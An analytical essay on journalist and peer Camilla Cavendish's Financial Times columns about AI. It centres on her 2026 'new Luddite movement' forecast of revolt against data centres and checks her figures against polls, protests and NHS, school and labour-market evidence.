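# Camilla Cavendish's Financial Times columns on AI, regulation and society

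## Who Camilla Cavendish is and what she writes

Camilla Cavendish is a British journalist and member of the House of Lords who writes a weekly opinion column for the Financial Times (FT). From May 2015 to July 2016 she ran the Number 10 Policy Unit, the Downing Street team that advises the prime minister, under David Cameron. Her column covers British and international affairs, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one subject among many. She has written about jobs, devices that record brain signals, the data centres that train and run AI models, and how far governments should let technology companies set the pace. She brings most of this together in *The new Luddite movement* (2026). The title refers to the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s in disputes over pay, conditions and jobs. Cavendish warns that today's voters could do something similar to data centres.

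### From newspapers to Downing Street

Before becoming a journalist, Cavendish was a McKinsey consultant, an aid worker and chief executive of the trust that rebuilt London's South Bank, according to the Orwell Foundation's profile, *Camilla Cavendish*. She joined The Times in 2002 and stayed for a decade as a columnist and associate editor, becoming chief leader writer in 2010. Leaders are unsigned editorials that express a newspaper's view, so she has written on a paper's behalf as well as her own.

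Cavendish made her name at The Times with a campaign about the family courts, where judges decide whether the state may take children from their parents. She argued that the Children Act 1989 and the courts' own practices were producing injustices, in hearings mostly closed to reporters. The campaign won her the Paul Foot Award for campaigning journalism in 2008, and the following year Jack Straw, then justice secretary, opened the courts to the media. The Orwell Foundation credits her articles with persuading the government to make the change.

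She moved to The Sunday Times in 2012. In 2013, while still at the paper, she joined the board of the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, and led the Cavendish Review of healthcare assistants and support workers for the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt. Cameron appointed her head of the Downing Street Policy Unit on 21 May 2015, two weeks after winning a general election, and she left on the day he did, 13 July 2016. She was only the second woman to lead the unit, according to *Camilla Cavendish*, the biography on her publisher Penguin's website.

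Her best-known work in Downing Street was on the Soft Drinks Industry Levy. Companies that make or import sugary drinks pay it at a rate that rises with the sugar content, so manufacturers can pay less by cutting the sugar. Cavendish called the link between sugary drinks and obesity "clear and stark", and she usually gets the credit for persuading Cameron and his chancellor, George Osborne, to act on it. Harvard Medical School's faculty profile, *Camilla Cavendish, MA, MPA*, calls her the author of the legislation, which is generous. She won the argument inside government, but Parliament passed the levy in 2017 and it took effect in April 2018, nearly two years after she had left. She therefore writes about AI regulation having already helped to introduce a levy on a profitable industry's product.

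### The House of Lords and her declared interests

Cameron nominated her for a life peerage in his resignation honours, and she became Baroness Cavendish of Little Venice in September 2016. She sat as a Conservative for three months before giving up the party whip.

Cavendish is now a crossbench peer, according to *Baroness Cavendish of Little Venice* on the parliamentary monitoring site TheyWorkForYou. The official record, UK Parliament's *Baroness Cavendish of Little Venice*, lists her as a Conservative until 13 December 2016 and as non-affiliated from the next day until 23 October 2019. Some published accounts still call her non-affiliated, which is about seven years out of date. Crossbenchers are an organised group of independent peers with their own convenor, while non-affiliated peers belong neither to that group nor to a party.

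Members of the Lords must register outside interests, and two of Cavendish's are relevant to what she writes about AI. *Baroness Cavendish of Little Venice*, Consolidate's copy of her register entries, lists her as a columnist for the FT (an entry of 2 June 2025) and a non-executive director of the Department of Health and Social Care (4 February 2025). Non-executive directors sit on a department's board to advise and challenge the people who run it. Cavendish, who writes that AI could relieve doctors and nurses of form-filling, has therefore had a seat on the board of the department responsible for the health service in England.

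Her other relevant interest is copyright. On 28 January 2025 she spoke in the Lords on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which peers were using to fight the government over AI developers' use of copyrighted work. According to Parallel Parliament, she declared an interest as a rights holder, meaning that she owns copyright herself. Sixteen months later she complained in the FT about technology "plutocrats" who "breach copyright". Both interests are public and neither makes her wrong, but she is, or could be, one of the people harmed by the breaches she criticises.

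### What a signed column is

Harvard Medical School describes Cavendish's Financial Times column as prominent and says it appears every Saturday. The World Economic Forum, in its profile *Camilla Cavendish*, places the column in FT Weekend. Both call it an "op-ed", which means a signed opinion article.

A columnist starts from a preference and argues for it, whereas a news reporter establishes what happened, attributes disputed claims and keeps her own preferences out of the copy. The columnist still has to get her facts right, but she chooses which ones to use and has less than a thousand words. In the May 2026 column, for instance, Cavendish names YouGov and King's College London as the sources of her polling figures but leaves out the sample sizes and the wording of the questions. This level of detail is normal for a column but would be low for a news report. Without those details, each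 of her figures needs checking before anyone relies on it.

An FT editorial, by contrast, runs under the label "The FT View", carries no byline and states the newspaper's own position. QOSHE's aggregator page *Artificial Intelligence* includes one from mid-June 2026, about three weeks after Cavendish's Luddite column, headlined "The White House's capricious controls on Anthropic". (Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models.) According to its summary line, an opaque American policy "risks hampering AI development". Cavendish had a different worry in May, that AI was moving too fast for anyone to control. Someone could still agree with the editorial and want AI to slow down, since a government can regulate badly in either direction.

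Some of her critics have missed the distinction. In *The New Luddite Movement and Artificial Intelligence's jobs massacre under Capitalism* (2026), a reply posted on a socialist blog on 25 May, the writer introduces Cavendish by name but then treats her argument as the newspaper's. The blogger claims that the FT promotes the "new Luddism" on behalf of the City of London and Wall Street, to steer workers' anger somewhere harmless, and writes, "The FT will never ask: who owns these AI systems?" One signed column is poor evidence for such a claim about the whole newspaper. As a criticism of Cavendish herself, the charge is about half right. She does ask who gains, fears a contest that enriches a few at the expense of the many, and proposes new trade unions, but she doesn't discuss who should own the systems. The blogger also says she advocates a Luddite revolt, when in fact she predicts one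 and urges others to head it off.

The Tax Research UK post *Should we live in fear of AI* (2026) is friendlier to Cavendish but makes a milder version of the same mistake. It expresses surprise at finding a "revolutionary call to arms" in the FT. The surprise is fair, because few FT columns end by contemplating the shooting of protesters. But Cavendish, a former head of the Policy Unit, was making a forecast, and she would evidently prefer that ministers acted first.

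### Her columns on AI

Two of her columns that discuss AI are available in full outside the FT's paywall. A standfirst is the line beneath a newspaper headline that sums up the argument.

- Early 2023: *Humanity is sleepwalking into a neurotech disaster*, on brain data and the use of AI to interpret it. The website Today in the Markets republished it without a standfirst.
- May 2026, out by the 23rd: *The new Luddite movement*, on public anger at AI. The standfirst warns that if governments fail to slow AI down, voters "might take matters into their own hands".

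A weekly columnist writes about 150 pieces in three years, so two columns cannot represent everything Cavendish has written or thought about AI over that time. But they do show her views at two quite different moments, early in the public excitement about chatbots and well into the backlash.

The earlier column appears to date from 2023, since Cavendish places the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling of June 2022 in "last June" and discusses a new book, published in March 2023, by Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University. The column is about neurotechnology, devices that record and analyse electrical signals from the nervous system. Cavendish begins with examples of data that people had already given away without much thought. After the ruling, American women deleted period-tracking apps for fear that prosecutors would use the records. In Ohio in 2016, a man was accused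 of arson after data from his pacemaker cast doubt on his claim that a house fire was an accident. In 2018, soldiers were found to have revealed the sites of secret bases through a fitness app.

Cavendish argues that brain data comes next. More than 5,000 companies in mining, construction and other industries were already using headsets that track brainwaves to check that workers were alert. She grants that this may save lives, but she is "squeamish" about how easily an employer could extend it from lorry drivers to anyone whose mind might be wandering. She adopts Farahany's prediction that AI and neuroscience will combine to invade mental privacy, and quotes Farahany's warning that algorithms are getting better at translating brain activity into what people feel or imagine. She also cites a paper from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, which found that few of the many AI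 strategies then in circulation even mentioned human rights.

She is careful not to overstate the technology. "This is not yet mind-reading," she writes, and brain-computer interfaces cannot serve as lie detectors. There is correspondingly little evidence that anyone was abusing brain data. On the most alarming possibility, that the Chinese Communist party uses AI to judge its members' loyalty from their faces and brain signals, she says only that "there are fears" of it. She argues for acting before the harm arrives, by analogy with social media. Governments stayed passive about social media for years, she says, and societies got radicalisation, suicide and extreme pornography. How far social media caused those things is disputed, and Cavendish does not discuss this. She cites Chile as a country that acted early, having written "neuro-rights" into its constitution and begun preparing a law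 on technologies that record or alter brain activity. She closes by calling for lawyers, which she admits she rarely does.

*The new Luddite movement* came out in the week ending Saturday 23 May 2026. The blogger at Tax Research UK wrote on the 24th that he had read it the day before, and Cavendish's column regularly appears on Saturdays. The news in it also fits that week. Cavendish writes that "this week" the bank Standard Chartered announced it would end 8,000 roles and students booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at a graduation speech. Copies with a June date are reposts.

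Cavendish argues that AI could serve everyone. It might help to crack nuclear fusion or find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and it could already take paperwork off social workers and nurses. But she says the companies spend more time launching consumer products than talking about such goals, and competition drives them to go faster even though they know the risks. The public mostly sees scams, job losses and "slop", slang for low-grade AI-generated material. Cavendish doubts that rivals in a winner-takes-all business will agree to hold back if it costs them profit. She also finds the usual remedies for lost jobs inadequate, such as more apprenticeships and a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. She concludes that somebody has to slow the technology down, and if governments do not, she expects voters to try it themselves, starting with the data centres.

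The demand on governments is plainest in the standfirst, which an editor writes at most newspapers. In her own text, Cavendish says only that voters will not wait forever for "someone to slow things down". Her only specific request to politicians is to ban civilian autonomous vehicles, to protect people who drive for a living. Such a ban would not slow the companies racing to build the most capable models.

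## The warning of a public revolt against AI

*The new Luddite movement* opens with Cavendish's account of how mill owners shot Ned Ludd's weavers when they took hammers to the new looms. She wonders how today's technology bosses would respond if voters went from holding placards outside data centres to smashing up the buildings, which she thinks "seems likely".

Cavendish bases her warning on the gap between what the industry promises and what the public gets. Some bosses talk about scientific breakthroughs while others "boast with apparent glee" about eliminating white-collar jobs. She cites polls showing that distrust has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. She calls the fear of losing work "rational", even though nobody yet knows whether AI will displace people permanently. Data centres draw the anger because they are the part of AI that people can see. If nobody slows AI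 down, she expects the middle and working classes to revolt together, in numbers too large to put down by force.

Cavendish's argument is weakest where it moves from distrust to sabotage. Most people who tell a pollster that they dislike something never attack it. The only people she shows acting on their dislike are students booing a speaker, protesters with placards and state legislators debating bans. Her forecast also softens, from smashing that "seems likely" near the start to voters who "may" take things into their own hands by the end. She gives no date, so the forecast could come true in 2026 or 2036.

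Cavendish predicts sabotage without endorsing it. But she doesn't condemn the saboteurs in advance either, and her sympathies are fairly clear.

### The original Luddites

Cavendish's history is imprecise. Ned Ludd supposedly smashed two stocking frames, which are knitting machines, not looms, in a fit of rage in 1779. The New Statesman notes that he may be fictional. The movement that used his name ran from 1811 to 1817. It began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread to Lancashire weavers and to Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand.

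Cavendish is right that the Luddites opposed low pay and poor conditions as well as the technology, and she suggests trade unions for that reason. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* describes them as skilled workers who feared what the machines would do to their lives and who would control them. They tried compromise and dialogue before they smashed machines, as the Independent on Saturday's *Why we should all be Luddites* (2023) points out.

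The shootings happened too. When Luddites attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire in April 1812, the owner and his guards fired from inside and two of the attackers died. But the state did far more than the owners to crush the movement. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Cavendish leaves out the state's role and asks only how the "tech titans" will respond, although the police would respond before them.

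Like opponents of AI today, the Luddites objected that a few owners were taking the gains while others lost out, and that nobody had asked them. Their methods are less comparable. A Luddite usually broke the machines of an employer in his own trade, which put pressure on someone who could raise his pay. Few people who live near a data centre work for its owner or have lost a job to its computers, and the owner can often move the work to another site.

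A bigger difference is that most Luddites, whom the standfirst calls the "predecessors" of today's voters, could not vote, and the law banned their trade unions. Opponents of a data centre in 2026 can vote and join a union, so they have much less need to smash machines.

### The figures she relies on

Most of Cavendish's numbers are accurate, though several need a date or a condition that she leaves out. Her "almost three quarters" of Americans who think AI is moving too fast is 71 per cent in a YouGov poll for The Economist (YouGov, 2026). Another 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent too slow. YouGov interviewed 1,549 adult citizens from 9 to 11 May, and the margin of error was 3.5 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). About three weeks later, YouGov found 65 per cent saying "too quickly". The three answers add up to 100 per cent in the first poll, but 12 per cent of people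 in the second gave none of them, so some of the fall may only be because people could say they were unsure in the second poll.

Her other American figure, that half the public thinks AI will reduce people's ability to form meaningful relationships, seems to come from a different pollster. YouGov's article on the May poll doesn't mention relationships. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, gives exactly this result, with 50 per cent expecting AI to worsen this ability and 5 per cent expecting it to improve it. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, so the data on what Americans "now believe" was eleven months old. The finding is still solid, and comes from a larger sample than YouGov's.

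Cavendish is also right that distrust has grown. In the Pew surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), published a week before her column, cites YouGov polling in which negative views rose from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

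The polls give some support to her claim that the revolt would cross class lines. In YouGov's May poll, 56 per cent of people with family incomes below $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs their families depend on, compared with 47 per cent of people with higher incomes. Yet *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbot use was rising while opinions of AI stayed mostly negative. It seems harder to recruit people to wreck a service they use.

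For Britain, Cavendish cites King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), for which the polling company Opinium asked 2,000 people aged 16 and over whether they agreed that "AI is positive for humanity". She correctly reports that 24 per cent agreed, but omits that only 39 per cent disagreed. More than a third took neither side or didn't know.

The figure on civil unrest comes from a separate sample of 1,000 university students, 34 per cent of whom chose the statement that AI would eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause unrest. Another 33 per cent expected job losses too slow for that. Students were the group most likely to expect unrest, compared with 22 per cent of the general public and 10 per cent of employers. But they were also much keener on AI than the public, with 43 per cent calling it positive for humanity. Cavendish suggests that students "may be first to mount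 the barricades". The survey shows that a third of them expect unrest, but not that they plan to take part in it.

Cavendish correctly reports the rise in Irish data centres' share of electricity use, but her explanation for it is mostly wrong. She writes that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is pushing up energy consumption, and cites as evidence that data centres use 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity, up from 5 per cent in 2015. Ireland's Central Statistics Office gives the same percentages for 2015 and 2024, and 23 per cent for 2025, but it counts every kind of data centre, including those that store photographs and run company software. The share had already reached 18 per cent in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year, so 13 of the 17 percentage points were added before the AI boom.

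Cavendish writes that "if current trends continue", data centres may account for nearly half of the power-sector emissions that US climate targets allow. That projection depends on how the centres are powered. The Center for Biological Diversity's *AI Data Center Boom Threatens U.S. Climate Goals* (2025) puts the share at 44 per cent of what the 2035 target permits if the new centres run mainly on gas, and 4 per cent if they run entirely on renewable energy. The Center is a campaigning group, but developers do seem to be choosing gas. In August, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg analysis of 99 gas plants proposed for data centres. Together they would emit about 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a fifth of what the US power industry emitted in 2025, though developers may not build them all.

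Finally, Cavendish says that at least 12 US states had debated temporary bans on building data centres "since August". This matches the watchdog Good Jobs First's count of states where legislators had filed such bills by 9 March, reproduced in OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma is among 12 states considering data center bans* (2026). But filing a bill commits a state to very little. No state had passed one by then, according to KBIA (2026), a Missouri radio station, and a South Dakota committee had already shelved that state's bill. Cavendish could have used a stronger example by the time she wrote. Both houses of Maine's legislature had passed a ban lasting until late 2027, and only the governor's veto in April stopped it, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

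### What people did between May and December 2026

Some people took up the Luddite name without breaking anything. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) describes students forming Luddite clubs and giving up their smartphones, and anonymous activists in New York running a "Summer of Ludd", a series of events free of social media.

The opposition to data centres was more consequential, and most of it went through governments. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres. Her order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity while officials study the effects on the grid, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the order lasts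 for up to a year. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a briefing for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that by August more than 100 local governments had enacted their own bans or restrictions, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion of projects.

In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Opposition in these places was already strong enough to force a vote, so the result exaggerates national opposition, but it is still very lopsided. Voters worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction, according to Betz's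 *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026).

Data centres also featured in bigger races, especially in Texas. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that the incoming Democratic senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that may cost $3.3 billion, and that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". Cavendish similarly complains that a few people are getting rich at everyone else's expense.

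US police arrested at least 37 people over data centre protests between January and early August 2026, and most of them had acted peacefully, according to Morales (2026) in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*. In September, Gliha and Freeman (2026) found in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that local officials were also receiving threats.

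Two incidents look more like what Cavendish had in mind. In Montreal in September, about ten people smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and vandalised another AI company's building nearby. One of them sprayed "burn the data centers" on a wall (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). But the targets were offices, and the group was tiny.

The second was in Amsterdam on 6 November, during two days of protest across Europe. Several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data centre, and some climbed the fences in front of the police, according to eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026) adds that others climbed a crane and set off flares. Police arrested 150 to 200 people for trespass, and reported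 resistance, clashes and damage, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that police also seized break-in tools.

The Amsterdam protest is the best evidence for Cavendish's forecast, but the people involved were not quite the ones she predicted. A climate and justice group organised it, and Extinction Rebellion joined. *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that pro-Palestinian activists then stormed the site, angry that Microsoft sells computing services to the Israeli military. These were committed campaigners with several causes, and nothing suggests that AI had taken their jobs.

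Cavendish was right that anger at AI would turn into action against data centres, but so far she has been mostly wrong about the form that action would take. *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*, a Financial Times newsletter from June 2026, was more accurate. It predicted that the backlash would come through elections, with populists campaigning for AI taxes and bans in particular industries. But Cavendish had predicted sabotage if governments failed to act, and in New York and many American towns they did act. Still, pausing construction in one place does little to slow AI itself, since companies can build elsewhere, and people who worry mainly about their jobs have got much less of what they want than people worried about their electricity bills.

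### Two replies to the column

Richard Murphy, who writes the Tax Research UK blog, largely shares Cavendish's fear. He thinks it reasonable to expect violent opposition to AI and to expect a state to shoot at the opponents. He is less sure about her last line. He argues that conflicts end by attrition, so either the objectors win by sheer numbers or the wealthy buy their submission, as he says the Manchester mill owners "bought off Ned Ludd". He admits he doesn't know which it would be.

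Murphy's example of bribery is poor because the man in it may not have existed, and the real Luddites faced soldiers and the gallows. But his doubt is a good one. The British state didn't have to shoot all the Luddites. It hanged some and frightened the rest, and the movement was over by 1817. One of Murphy's readers replied that a state needs people to do the shooting, and those people may fear AI too. Another pointed to the AI-controlled drones already flying in Ukraine.

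Murphy also says that resentment of AI is strongest among the young, which the polls only partly support. In YouGov's May survey, 64 per cent of Americans under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The young were more likely to fear for their jobs, but they were also the most optimistic age group about AI's long-term effects.

*The New Luddite Movement and Artificial Intelligence's jobs massacre under Capitalism* makes a Marxist case against the idea of a new Luddism. It speaks respectfully of the original Luddites as an early working-class resistance, but regards the modern version as a middle-class pose that "confuses the tool with the social relations" governing its use. It argues that workers should take over AI, and promotes a chatbot called Socialism AI as a start.

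This criticism is unfair to Cavendish, who complains about concentrated wealth and hardly blames the technology itself. The critic's point about ownership is stronger, because she never discusses it and a moratorium on construction would not change who owns AI. He also predicted that the FT would never raise the question of ownership. About two weeks later, the FT newsletter reported that Donald Trump had backed a plan to give the public stakes in AI companies.

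## AI in public services and in place of workers

Cavendish likes AI that takes over the tedious parts of a job, but not the whole job. She approves of using it to fill in forms for social workers, doctors and nurses, to personalise learning by adapting lessons to each pupil, and to deliver information faster. She dislikes it taking over jobs in banking and driving. She wants workers to "collaborate with AI, not be replaced by it", and says this has already happened in radiology.

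The distinction is sensible, but it depends more on how an employer uses a tool than on the tool itself. If software saves every nurse in a hospital an hour a day, the hospital can give that time to patients or employ fewer nurses. In a Guardian essay of January 2026, which Federation Bot quotes, the technology critic Cory Doctorow says he would be delighted if a hospital used AI to give its radiologists a second opinion, even if they then got through 98 X-rays a day instead of 100. But in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says AI companies promise investors that bosses will fire workers, keep half their salaries and spend the other half on the AI.

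### Health and social care

Long before ChatGPT, Cavendish led a 2013 review of healthcare assistants and support workers, who do much of the washing, feeding and lifting in hospitals and care homes. She recommended common training standards across health and social care, a "Certificate of Fundamental Care" in language that patients would understand, and a link between assistants' training and nurses' training. Most of this work is physical, so software that writes notes does little to help the people who do it.

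Cavendish's FT writing on care is more about people than machines. In *Making old age better is possible*, written in 2024 after the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, dropped a planned cap on care costs, she argued that care should keep old people independent for as long as possible. She had watched a humanoid robot in Japan lead morning exercises alongside a physiotherapist, and had visited old ladies in Holland with a nurse who brings her dog. But she doesn't mention AI, and her main proposals are intensive rehabilitation, more control for people over their own care budgets, and an insurance fund that everyone pays into, like those in Germany and Japan.

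The National Health Service (NHS) is now testing her hope about form-filling on a very large scale. Six weeks after the Luddite column, NHS England explained how it would spend £10 billion on technology over three years. *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* puts the expected benefits at £41 billion over a decade. The plans include an AI tool in the NHS App that asks patients about their condition and directs them to the right service, and software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. More than 500,000 staff are also getting Microsoft's Copilot assistant, after a trial in which workers cut their administrative work by an average of two days a month. The £10 billion also pays for cyber security and a single patient record.

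The note-taking software most closely matches what Cavendish describes. It transcribes the conversation and writes a clinical summary, which the doctor checks. A trial led by Great Ormond Street Hospital at nine London sites found that clinicians spent 23.5 per cent more time interacting with patients, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*. The FT editorial *The transformative potential of AI in healthcare* adds that their time spent on documentation fell by more than half. In the emergency department at St George's Hospital in south London, a pilot saved clinicians an average of 47 minutes per shift, enough for each to see one more patient.

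An American randomised trial found a much smaller saving. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI note-takers or to neither. Doctors with the first product spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than the comparison group, while the second made no significant difference. The doctors used the software in only about a third of their appointments, which lowered the average saving, but some doctors in a national rollout will also be reluctant to use it.

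Checking the notes also takes time. Phil Whitaker, a GP, writes in *Doctors, beware the AI scribe* (2025) that he spends longer editing the computer's notes than he saves by not writing them. He is only one doctor, but a trial that counts typing time but not checking time would miss this problem.

*AI might help the NHS*, an article from the publisher of the British Medical Journal, objects that the NHS is holding AI to a lower standard than drugs. A new medicine needs regulatory approval, an assessment of its value by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and, normally, randomised trials before doctors use it widely. This is a good objection, particularly for the triage tool, because sending a seriously ill patient to a pharmacist could do real harm. In the first trial of that tool, at a GP practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29 per cent.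 That is welcome, but it doesn't show whether patients were sent to the right service.

NHS England partly concedes the point in *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026), published in August. It raises the total to £43 billion but describes the evidence for AI note-taking and triage as "weaker" than for the rest. To allow for this, it uses a confidence percentage to scale down each expected benefit before adding them up. For the part of the programme that includes note-taking, the percentages run from 2 to 30, and the total still comes to £15.3 billion. If NHS England simply multiplied each benefit by its percentage, the benefits must have totalled at least £51 billion before the reduction.

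Most of that £15.3 billion is the value of staff time, which NHS England calculates by multiplying the hours saved by what an hour of that time costs. It says the savings would release cash only if hospitals then spent less on permanent or agency staff, and it is not counting on this for now. But a Treasury that wants its £10 billion back has a reason to press for those cuts, and some people could then lose their jobs as AI takes over the form-filling, as Cavendish wants it to.

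### Schools

Cavendish mentions personalised learning only briefly in the Luddite column, and the evidence for it is weaker than for medical notes. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, reported in *Insights from early adopters of artificial intelligence in schools* (2025) that AI can certainly save teachers time. Half of the teachers who answered a government survey were using generative AI. But Ofsted found no conclusive evidence of AI's benefits, particularly on whether it improves learning.

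Parents may not want much of it either. An opinion article in Education Week (2026) argues that most parents value school partly because it is social. Its author asks at parents' evenings whether his children are making friends and respecting their teachers. He notes that even Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, set up a small school at home for his own and other children when he could have hired tutors.

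In schools too, the line between helping workers and replacing them is blurred. O'Malley, in *AI is going to break how schools work*, says nobody wants to discuss the awkward possibility that AI could do the teaching as well as the paperwork. The National Education Union has already objected to a government-funded AI tool for planning lessons, saying it undermines teachers' autonomy. Cavendish does not say whether she sees lesson planning as paperwork, as a minister would, or as part of the craft, as many teachers do.

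### Radiology

Radiology is a good example for Cavendish to use, because a famous forecast about it was wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals bought the software but still employ radiologists. According to City Journal, the United States has now approved more than 1,200 AI medical applications, up from roughly 40 a decade ago, and most of them help doctors read scans.

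Demand for radiologists has gone up. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, and that average pay had reached $520,000. She gives several reasons. AI software often does worse in real hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers are reluctant to let it work alone, and radiologists do much more than read scans, such as advising other doctors.

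So far the collaboration seems to have improved the quality of the work more than its speed. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard Medical School professor who co-founded a radiology AI company, says that AI already helps detect urgent conditions earlier but is not yet "making people faster at what they do". This is similar to the hospital Doctorow said would delight him. It also helps explain why the jobs survived, since a hospital has no reason to employ fewer doctors if a tool catches more tumours but saves no time.

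This could change as the models improve. The Morning Star describes a test on 76 emergency cases in which an AI model, working from the raw hospital records, got the diagnosis right or very nearly right in 51, compared with 41 and 42 for two expert doctors. Two other researchers said that AI might do better alone than with a doctor on certain tasks. If that is true of diagnosis, collaboration would make it worse, and Cavendish would have to defend collaboration on other grounds.

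In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argue that humans are stronger in communication, empathy and ethical judgement, and want AI that makes "good doctors even better". Cavendish apparently agrees, since JLA, an agency that offers her as a speaker, says she foresees doctors "needing more EQ than IQ" (emotional skill more than cleverness). But a health service could accept all this and still have a machine make the diagnosis and a nurse, who costs less than a doctor, explain it.

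### Job losses and the Luddite fallacy

The "Luddite fallacy" is economists' term for the belief that new technology causes lasting mass unemployment. They argue that when a machine lets fewer people make the same amount of cloth, cloth gets cheaper. Customers then buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, and both create jobs. Weavers may suffer badly in the meantime, but over a generation or two the number of jobs recovers and people are richer.

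The argument holds only if there is other work that people do better than machines. AI might change that, because a model that can do one kind of office work can often learn the next. The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* explains the disagreement by comparison with the horse and cart. Optimists point out that cart drivers found other jobs when the motor car arrived, while pessimists reply that people are now in the position of the horses, which the car replaced.

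Cavendish asks whether fears of job losses are a Luddite fallacy and answers that "it's not yet clear". She is right not to choose, since the economists' argument against such fears is about the long run and generative AI has been in wide use for only four years.

She is also right that people can fear for their jobs without believing the fallacy. A bank clerk who loses her job at 50 gains little if the economy takes until she is 80 to recover.

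Her evidence is Standard Chartered, which she says described its 8,000 job cuts as replacing "lower-value human capital" with AI. But the announcement describes a plan, and a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to credit AI, because that sounds better to investors than a shortage of business. Job cuts at one bank also can't settle the question she leaves open, since particular firms cut jobs in every earlier wave of technology too.

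Other research suggests that displacement has begun, though unevenly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks and did not appear where they use it to help them do their work, which is good evidence that Cavendish's distinction matters.

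Computer programmers are probably the clearest case of AI replacing workers. A 2026 essay in the London Review of Books argues that job losses in medicine, law and banking are still only possible, whereas in programming "the technology works, and the jobs are disappearing". Cavendish doesn't mention programmers, although they would have supported her argument better than a single bank.

Workers who keep their jobs do not necessarily get an easier life. Naked Capitalism's *As AI’s Power Grows, So Does Our Workday* (2025) reports that people in occupations exposed to AI were working longer hours and had less time for leisure and friends, even though AI let them finish the same tasks more efficiently. A nurse who spends less time filling in forms because of AI may be given more patients, which could be good for the patients but would not quite give the nurse the relief that Cavendish has in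 mind.

### A ban on driverless cars

Cavendish proposes banning civilian autonomous vehicles to give citizens "at least some reassurance". She argues that too many people rely on driving for their income and that the benefits of replacing them are "unconvincing". She doesn't say whether the ban would cover private cars as well as taxis and lorries, or whether it would be permanent.

The first reason has some force. TechRadar's *Driverless cars and an automated future are a big problem* counts 600,000 lorry drivers and more than 200,000 cab drivers in Britain, and nearly 4 million driving jobs in the United States. These figures are old and rough and leave out bus drivers, but driving clearly employs a large number of people. How soon those jobs might go is less certain. IBTimes UK's *Robots will take our jobs*, published while Mark Carney ran the Bank of England, predicted that almost all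 British driving jobs would go within a decade or so. Carney left in 2020, and most of the drivers are still at work.

Some of the work would also shift to other jobs. In an FT article that MIT News summarises, the researcher Ashley Nunes looked at the support and safety staff behind the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, and concluded that "driverless will not mean humanless". But these jobs are unlikely to replace all those lost, because a firm that needed as many people as before would have little reason to remove the driver.

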